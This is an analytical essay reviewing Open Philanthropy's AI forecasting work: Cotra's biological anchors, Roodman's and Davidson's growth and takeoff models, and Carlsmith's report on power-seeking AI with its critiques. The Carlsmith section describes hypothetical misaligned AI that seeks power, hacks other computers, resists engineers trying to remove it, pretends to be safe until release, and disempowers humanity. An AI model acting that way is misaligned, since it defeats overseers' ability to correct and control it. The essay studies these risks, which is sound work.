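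Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error in this part of the model. He was less convincing about the forecast as a whole, because the model also omits obstacles that could delay AI. Companies might fail to find enough data, hardware might stop improving early, or a sufficiently large network might not learn what Cotra hoped. Undiscovered ideas make a date of 2050 too late only if they speed up progress more than undiscovered obstacles slow it down. Yudkowsky estimated neither effect and offered no distribution of his own to compare with Cotra's.

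He also quoted "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always place powerful AI about 30 years after the time of writing. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. The match could suggest that she had adjusted her inputs until the answer felt respectable, but this is weak evidence because her earlier guesses had implied a sooner date.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report didn't make about how people would build transformative AI. Cotra asked how much computation would probably be enough, and didn't claim that engineers would copy a brain or re-run evolution. A method that needed less computation would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky added that if someone expected AI soon for other reasons, the report gave them no reason to change their mind.

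In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he explained how he used the report and agreed that it had most of the weaknesses he had heard people mention. He valued the method as a way to set rough limits on the plausible dates rather than to pick out a year.

This is a good defence of the later limit. Many people in 2020 thought that transformative AI might be centuries away. To keep that view after reading Cotra, they would have to argue that even the computation of all animal evolution wouldn't be enough, or that progress in hardware and algorithms would end well short of her limits. Both are possible, but they are specific claims that people can debate. However, the later limit is only as reliable as the trends it is based on. The evolution anchor becomes affordable this century only if a dollar eventually buys about a million times as much computation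 as it did in the mid-2020s.

The defence is much weaker for the earlier limit. Only Cotra's argument about profitable companies rules out early dates, and it covers little beyond the amounts of computation that companies had already tried. If Karnofsky was right that the report shouldn't reassure someone who expects AI soon, it mainly shows that transformative AI probably won't take longer than a century. A foundation choosing between preparing for 2030 and preparing for 2050 needs to know more than that. Cotra had also published a probability for each year, and readers naturally repeated the median.

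### Alexander's partial defence and the role of the trends

Alexander accepted much of Yudkowsky's case but thought the report deserved some weight. He relied on the assumptions that the efficiency of human inventions is usually within a few orders of magnitude of nature's and that AI progress depends fairly reliably on computation.

Cotra had some evidence for the first assumption. Her adviser Paul Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. The comparisons were few and quick, and nobody knew whether training a mind is more like running a machine or making one. Still, they are evidence against the claim that biology is no guide at all. Each factor of ten shifts the date by about three or four years in Cotra's model, so an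 anchor that is wrong by up to a factor of 1,000 moves it by up to about a decade either way. As for the second assumption, systems such as GPT-3 had improved greatly with size by early 2022, although nobody had shown that this would continue up to transformative AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the biological anchors had much effect on the report's forecast. On this view, the forecast depends mainly on one or two trends, above all the falling price of computation, and the biology makes a simple extrapolation look more elaborate than it is.

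Forecasts from a 2022 tournament show that Nostalgebraist was right that the trends matter a great deal. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's estimates of the computation needed in 2020 but replaced her trends with the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. They expected faster progress in algorithms, which would halve the computation needed every 1.6 years. But they expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years, and spending to start at $35 million and double every 8.4 years. With these trends, the chance that training would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%.

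The choice of anchor still changes the date by decades. With Cotra's own trends, the simplified arithmetic gives 2036 for someone sure of the short horizon and 2063 for someone sure of the long one. In 2020 neither had a decisive argument against the other. Kokotajlo recalled that when he changed each input in the spreadsheet to the value he thought more accurate, the median came out at about 2030. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in August 2022. Four years later Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the report's disputed assumptions had held up but that its date was no longer plausible.

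## 2020 to 2023: reports on economic growth and the speed of AI takeoff

Cotra's model gave a 78% chance that by 2100 someone could afford to train AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Economists who forecast that far ahead usually expect growth to stay near its present rate or fall. If they are right, Cotra's forecast is badly wrong. Open Philanthropy therefore investigated economic growth. Between 2020 and 2023, David Roodman and Tom Davidson wrote four reports on growth, AI timelines and how quickly AI might overtake people.

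"Explosive growth" in these reports means world output grows by 30% or more a year. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that at that rate the economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tried to find out what history alone suggests about future growth. He assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. The first figure is a population of 4 million multiplied by $400 per person, an estimate of bare subsistence.

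Over this period growth got faster as the economy got bigger. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Roodman wanted a model that reproduced this pattern but also allowed for accidents such as the Black Death, so he borrowed mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In his model, growth at each moment depends on the size of the economy and on a random shock. He could then simulate history many times. In one run the economy took off before 3000 BCE, and in others it hadn't taken off by 5000 CE.

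Roodman ran 10,000 of these histories, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In the fitted model, starting from 2019, the chance of never reaching infinite output was 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median year for reaching it was 2047. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

### Why the model reaches infinity

Without the random shocks, and ignoring losses such as wear and tear, the model comes down to one equation:

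dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The growth rate is aY^b, where Y is output, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The growth rate is constant if b is 0 and rises with output if b is positive. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46.

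The equation has an exact solution when b is positive:

1. Collect the Y terms on one side: Y^−(1+b) dY = a dt.
2. Add up both sides from today, when output is Y₀, to time t: (Y₀^−b − Y^−b)/b = at.
3. Solve for Y: Y = (Y₀^−b − abt)^(−1/b).
4. The bracket shrinks to zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b), and at that moment Y is infinite.

Today's growth rate, g, is aY₀^b, so the time until Y becomes infinite is 1/(bg). This time is finite because each doubling takes only about 68% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and the whole infinite series takes about 63 years.

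Under this formula, the 2047 date is inconsistent with an economy growing at 3% a year. At that rate, and with b at 0.55, the economy would reach infinity about 61 years after 2019, in 2080. To get there by 2047, it would already have to be growing at about 6.5%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, noted that models of this kind typically imply current growth of about 7%. When he built a version that started from the actual recent growth rate, explosive growth came about 40 years later.

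Output can't be infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point. The solution doesn't show when, or whether output will first become enormous. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population's growth rate peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. A reader commenting under *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought it natural for such models to fail this way, after fitting well until people stopped having more children as their incomes rose.

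Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data up to 1700 and predicting output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. In the same test for 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile, while growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. The model failed to predict both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown, and its oldest data are mostly guesswork. Roodman concluded that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode, and he didn't treat 2047 as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then crashed.

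### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson's June 2021 report describes a mechanism for accelerating growth. Two factories can use the same design at once, though not the same machine. Roodman had illustrated the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, the economy can run a second copy of every workplace, so output doubles. If technology doubles too, each workplace also produces twice as much, and output quadruples. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

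The acceleration depends on every input growing when output grows. Davidson argued that this was true of people until about 1880. More output fed a larger population, the larger population had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Then people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output made them richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 without speeding up.

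Some evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. The chance of five regions matching this order by luck is 1 in 120, though they also differed in many ways besides population. The older growth figures are less helpful. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of the report, analysed them at greater length than Davidson and disagreed that they show growth accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. If growth made a single jump around that time, the loop explains much less of history.

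Davidson gave about 75% to a family of models in which new ideas get harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that these models need an exponentially growing population to keep growth steady, so it is not surprising that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. The models also predict that growth will slow as population growth does, so Davidson expected slower growth this century unless something like AI intervened. Roodman had found a problem with this explanation of steady growth. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, which may explain the delay, but nobody has a fully convincing theory of why growth has been so steady.

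### How AI could restore the feedback

In Davidson's simplest scenario, a company announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. People can then spend output on more robots, which do more work and produce more ideas. Labour therefore grows with output, as it did before 1880.

In a simple model where machines do all the work, doubling the number of machines doubles output. If each dollar of machines produces A dollars of output a year and people reinvest a share s of that output, then the stock of machines and output both grow at a rate of sA a year, ignoring wear and tear. For example, if each dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year and people reinvest a quarter of that, the economy grows by 10% a year. If better technology triples A, it grows by 30%.

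In today's economy, adding machines eventually stops raising output because there is no one left to use them. Davidson gave the example of handing out laptops, which raises output only until everyone has one. AI could remove this limit by replacing the user as well as the laptop.

AI may not have to replace every worker perfectly to cause explosive growth. Many of the models Davidson examined produce it once the "elasticity of substitution" between capital and labour exceeds 1, which roughly means that enough machinery can make up for the loss of any worker. But in a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while. To keep growth high, firms have to keep automating new tasks or automate everything.

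### The chance that such AI arrives in time

These models show what might happen if AI could replace workers. To judge how likely that is, Davidson looked at Cotra's report, which put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at about 70%, and at a survey of AI practitioners, whose average answer was about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. He also used his own much lower estimate of about 15%, from a report he had published in March.

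In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and how good it had become. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

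He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in n attempts, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/66. The chance of another 16 years without it is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, leaving a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

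Davidson's more general rule lets the forecaster choose the starting point:

chance of success at the next attempt = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success at the first attempt, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how much each failure counts. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the chance starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 if v is 1 and to 1/110 if v is 10.

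Davidson set v at 1. To choose N, he looked at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken, and settled on 300 as his central value. After 64 failures the yearly chance is 1/364, which adds up to about 4% by 2036.

Decades of failure to build AGI lower this estimate of the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5%, someone would have to believe that, even in 1956, people should have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years. This is a good answer to those who dismiss AGI because earlier researchers failed to build it.

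Besides counting each calendar year as an attempt, Davidson tried two other definitions. When he counted each percentage increase in total research effort, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. When he counted increases in the computation used for the largest AI systems, it was 15%. Research effort and computation were both growing so fast that the next 16 years would contain many attempts. He gave the three definitions equal weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

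The method's main weakness is that it ignores progress in AI. If AI improved spectacularly for six years without quite becoming AGI, the calendar version would still lower the yearly chance of AGI to 1/370. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but it makes the figures too low as systems improve. He meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it depends largely on the choice of N, and he called all his arguments for that choice fairly weak.

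### The probability of explosive growth

In the main text of the June report, Davidson gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of more than 10%. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. In an appendix, he put his own probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. That is consistent with the main text, but "more than 10%" understates what he believed.

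Either figure is far above what economists expected. Davidson cited a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Bell curves fitted to their answers would give explosive growth much less than a 1% chance. He pointed out that the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century, didn't mention AI, and didn't ask about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. These are fair criticisms, although they don't show that better questions would have changed the experts' minds. Davidson said he still wanted to find out why they were so confident.

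The economists Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl commented on the report, and Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec reviewed drafts in depth.

### Objections and replies

Economists often object that a few unautomated tasks could limit total output. If people still had to do 10% of all work, and AI did the rest instantly, everyone could move to the remaining tasks and output would rise at most tenfold. Davidson replied that AI might eventually do those tasks too, that firms might reorganise to avoid them, and that growth could speed up temporarily in any case. The last reply is the strongest, because a tenfold rise is almost nine years of growth at 30%, so a bottleneck could rule out permanent acceleration and still allow a period of explosive growth. But this depends on how quickly firms automate the other 90%. If it took them 50 years, the extra growth would average less than 5% a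 year.

Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, so growth should slow however many researchers there are. Davidson's models already included this. If AI can do research, the number of researchers can grow with output, and in most of his models it grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty. In the small model above, even slow technical progress keeps raising the growth rate once machines do all the work. This reply is convincing if AI replaces researchers completely, but much less so if it only helps them.

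Some critics thought 30% growth was too far outside experience, since even China's economy never sustained more than 10%. Davidson answered that people could have said the same before growth reached 0.3% around 1400 or 3% around 1900. That is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it isn't evidence that it will happen.

The economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data on wages, productivity and investment. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would arrive in about 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040. He thought it was weak evidence about the second half of the century, because the data ended in 2014 and covered the whole economy or the whole computer industry rather than machine learning.

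The hardest objections to answer are that governments might restrict AI, that mines and power stations take years to build, and that experiments on new medicines or materials can't all be hurried. Davidson replied that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge, that some businesses already grow by 30% a year, and that a single willing country would be enough. The size of that country would matter, however. One with 1% of world output that grew at 30% a year, while everyone else grew at 3%, would need about 20 years to match the rest of the world combined. Ultimate physical limits are less of a problem for his claim, since they could end explosive growth without preventing it. They might end it fairly soon, because output growing at 30% a year would increase a thousandfold in about 26 years.

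Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. This is the report's main weakness, because the final probability depends as much on permits, construction and supplies of materials as on the growth models he examined in great detail. Those models mostly leave such constraints out. The report still achieves its narrower aim of showing that economic theory gives no strong reason to reject Cotra's forecast. The standard models stop predicting steady growth once machines can replace workers, though they don't confirm her dates.

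### The takeoff model of 2023

The growth report treats AI that can replace workers as something that either exists or doesn't. Davidson (2023) examined the period in between in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the rise of AI from somewhat useful to better than people. He measured its length as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the work to AI after less than a year of preparation. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he weighted tasks by how much people earn for doing them.

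He started from Cotra's biological anchors model, in which hardware and algorithms improve along fixed trends whatever AI can do. Davidson made two large changes. Progress now depends on spending on research, which rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI starts doing some of that research before it can do all of it. The model works as a loop:

1. It tracks "effective compute", which is the computation in the largest training run multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2020.
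2. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that doing 100% takes 10,000 times as much as doing 20%.
3. AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times.
4. Faster research raises effective compute, so AI can do more tasks, including more of the research.

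Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public version of the model that lets readers change the assumptions. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations.

The length of takeoff depends mostly on the 10,000-fold gap and on how fast AI crosses it. Crossing takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought it would probably grow more than fivefold a year and could grow a hundredfold. In the simulations, having AI do part of the research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

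His probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, also depend heavily on how hard AGI is to train:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Training needs 10³⁶ FLOP (his median) | Training needs 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Computation in both columns is measured assuming 2020 algorithms. Davidson warned that his probabilities were "very much in flux". He also expected AI to go from matching people to greatly surpassing them in less than a year, unless people chose to slow down.

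*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) compared this kind of progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which rises gradually at every point but is still terrifying to ski down. People had often called such progress "slow takeoff" because it involves no sudden jump, but the model shows why that name can mislead.

### Why the model gives earlier dates

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't speed up anything until it is transformative, whereas in Davidson's, AI well short of AGI attracts investment and does useful research, so AGI arrives sooner. He reasoned that the world would avoid AGI by 2060 only if no AI built before 2040 was good enough to bring AGI within another couple of decades. He also moved his dates earlier because algorithms for language models were improving faster than he had expected, and because he expected that by the mid-2030s there would be enough spare computing power to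 run hundreds of millions of AI systems, which could shorten timelines by about five years if people found good ways to use it.

If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because AI begins to help with research sooner. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years in the model, AGI arrived three years later than before.

He had also worried about bottlenecks, thinking that AI able to do 90% of tasks would achieve little while people still had to do the other 10%. By 2023 he thought such AI would speed up research and attract so much money that AI would soon be able to do the last 10% too. This reasoning applies to tasks that better software can take over, but not to physical delays such as the time it takes to build a factory. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited thinking by AI raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the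 stock of physical equipment stay fixed.

Davidson expected AI to change the economy more slowly than its abilities improved. He guessed that organisations would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and opposition from workers. He gave a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it became capable of disempowering humanity, so ordinary growth figures could give very little warning.

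### The weak points of the takeoff model

The 10,000-fold gap is a guess, and much of the evidence for a smaller one comes from biology. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human tasks, tripling the size of a network, which would take only about ten times as much training computation, might be enough to cross the gap. But the comparison assumes that ability lies on a single scale, and AI is far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson noted that machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing the rest. AI could similarly reach 20% and then take decades to go further. He acknowledged that his model uses a single scale and therefore predicts a faster takeoff.

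*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* raised a different problem, the supply of good training data. AI-generated data might help, but it would have to match the real world in its details and in how often different things occur. A data shortage would slow the whole loop, since more computation is less useful without suitable data.

The model also kept Cotra's approach of estimating how much computation AGI would need with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median of 10³⁶ FLOP was higher than the median for her medium-horizon anchor, so his earlier dates came from faster progress rather than a lower estimate of the computation needed.

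In December 2025, in the thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky invited people to dispute his claim that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been badly wrong. One commenter agreed that Cotra's dates had been too late, but attributed this mainly to her model leaving out AI's help with research, which Davidson's model then added. Someone who had helped engineer the takeoff model recalled that Davidson had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, responding to reviewers and checking the results, and published it in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

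## 2021: the report on power-seeking AI

Cotra and Davidson estimated when transformative AI might arrive and how fast it might improve, but not how likely it was to take power away from people. Their colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had written the report on the brain's computing power, took up that question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be) from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

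He announced the work in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he described it as part of Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations but said the views were his own.

Carlsmith left out much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008. His argument doesn't require an AI to improve itself within days, a single AI to dominate the world, or any AI to maximise a utility function. He started from the more general worry that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". Other writers had supported this worry by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. Carlsmith found the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also couldn't influence how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

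### What counts as power-seeking

The argument is about AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware):

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
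- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to show what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

Carlsmith counted AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as an agentic planner because it plans its moves with a model of the game. But its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness.

Carlsmith called behaviour misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a system built to make money on the stock market buys shares that then fall, it has made a mistake but isn't misaligned. He compared misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

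Misaligned power-seeking is narrower than misaligned behavior in general. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during storms. This behavior is misaligned and could do serious harm. It becomes power-seeking if the AI also hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists engineers who try to remove it. Carlsmith thought this difference was crucial, because a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't try to stop people from correcting it.

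Carlsmith expected many misaligned APS systems to seek power because money, computers and influence help with almost any objective. Bostrom had called this idea "instrumental convergence". Carlsmith's example was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide and seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding and finding, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps. The experiment shows that simple systems can discover the value of resources, but not how hard this behavior is to train away, because nobody tried to discourage it.

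Some critics objected that most people don't seek power. Carlsmith answered that for most people the effort isn't worth it. Few would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's credence in each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six credences gives the probability that all six are true. The last column below shows what this probability would be if he had raised only that row's credence by 10 percentage points, or by 5 for the sixth premise, which was already at 95%.

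| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Total with this credence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
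| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith relied mainly on his own view of AI progress for the first premise, and that view drew on the foundation's other reports. In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was more than 65%. The first premise therefore depends partly on her estimates, so an error in her trends would affect both reports.

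Carlsmith gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for running a business, a laboratory or a military campaign. "Incentives" is meant broadly, so if people want tables and the cheapest ones are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems can do the same work without being APS systems. He noted that people had often wrongly claimed that AI would need a particular human ability to do a human task.

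The third premise was harder to judge. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and train it against visible attempts to gain power. On the other hand, a system might pretend to be safe until its developers released it, or a company might release it for profit despite the danger.

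The fourth premise involves about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. He still gave the premise a 65% probability, because he was pessimistic about international cooperation and expected careless developers to put pressure on careful ones.

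Even after such damage, people might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems, as some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. These responses could fail if AI improved too quickly, if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they had a good chance of winning. Carlsmith put the fifth premise at 40% and said he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

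### How the total moves

The total changes little when the credence in one premise changes, but a lot when all the credences change slightly. Raising every credence by 10 points (5 for the sixth) gives 12.7%, and lowering every one by 10 points gives 1.6%. Raising them all by 20 points, up to a limit of 100%, gives 26%. Two people who disagree only mildly about each premise can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of ten or more.

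Carlsmith found the same instability in his own estimate. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reasons in the note and no new credences for the separate premises. Modest changes would be enough to bring the total to 10%, such as raising each of the first five credences by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%.

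### Sequence thinking from a cluster-thinking foundation

The report uses sequence thinking, but under the cluster thinking that Karnofsky preferred for final decisions, its 5% estimate would be only one perspective among several. Carlsmith mentioned two others. First, the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions usually turn out wrong. Second, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

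He tried to account for both doubts in his six credences, so readers can't see how much the doubts lowered his overall estimate. A cluster thinker would have an easier time if the report had given credences based on the argument alone and then a separate adjustment for the doubts.

Karnofsky had warned in 2014 that one badly wrong number can make the result of a chain of estimates far too high, but the most common complaint about Carlsmith's chain is that its result is far too low.

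### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky described the problem during the 2016 American primaries. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump had passed four of them by the time Yudkowsky wrote, so by Silver's figures his chance should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

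Yudkowsky called this the multiple stage fallacy, and thought people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. If two stages each have a 50% chance, but the second is almost certain once the first has happened, the chance of both is nearly 50% and not 25%.
- They forget that an outcome can come about in other ways, without every stage on the list.
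- They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so adding stages keeps pushing the answer down. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give more than 11% to anything with ten stages.

One surprising election is weak evidence against a method. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier stages had succeeded, and he asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader relayed a comment from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, who recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

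Nate Soares of MIRI applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even this was probably too low because he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

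Soares also thought Carlsmith had framed the question backwards. In the report, disaster requires six things to go wrong, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thought survival required many things to go right. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a similar objection. In his December 2025 thread about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky repeated the charge of a multiple stage fallacy and blamed such estimates for misdirecting the organization's funding.

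Some criticism of this kind has been careless. One critic described the second premise as only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. The premise is about strong incentives to build agentic systems that also have advanced capability and strategic awareness, so an ordinary software agent wouldn't count.

### How well the replies work

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and cited Yudkowsky's post. His formula is correct because each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so any mistake has to be in the numbers. By the fifth premise, for example, readers have to imagine a world in which companies have released dangerous systems, earlier warnings haven't stopped them, and the damage has passed $1 trillion. Carlsmith wrote that things would then look dire, but he still thought people were more likely than not to avoid losing control. It is hard to say whether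 he had adjusted his credence enough, since nobody has seen such a world.

Carlsmith also reworded both the original version and the one with three premises in terms of things going well, and every version implied about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had deliberately made the numbers agree and was used to thinking in six steps. The positive versions don't address Soares's objection either. They only replace "this will happen" with "this won't happen" in the same chain of events, and don't list what success would require. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

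He accepted that the six premises leave out some routes to disaster. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, for instance, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore called the product a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Three premises are too few for the number of stages to matter much, and someone who gives a premise 20% isn't merely reluctant to say 95%. Soares acknowledged that the gap reflected real disagreement about AI. He expected an advanced system to be able to design tiny machines that would kill everyone at once, and thought the main obstacle was the quality of its thinking. A system that had worked out 90% of the design would have far less than 90% of the effect, so people might get little useful warning.

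Carlsmith doubted this. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. If dangerous AI improves in the same way, people will see many failures they can survive and learn from. This disagreement affects the fourth and fifth premises far more than the number of stages listed does.

### The published reviews

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and published 12 of the reviews with each reviewer's probabilities. These reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it. In the table, Soares's figures are for the three-premise version.

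| Reviewer | APS systems possible by 2070 (1) | Alignment much harder (3) | Full disempowerment (5) | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | over 77% |
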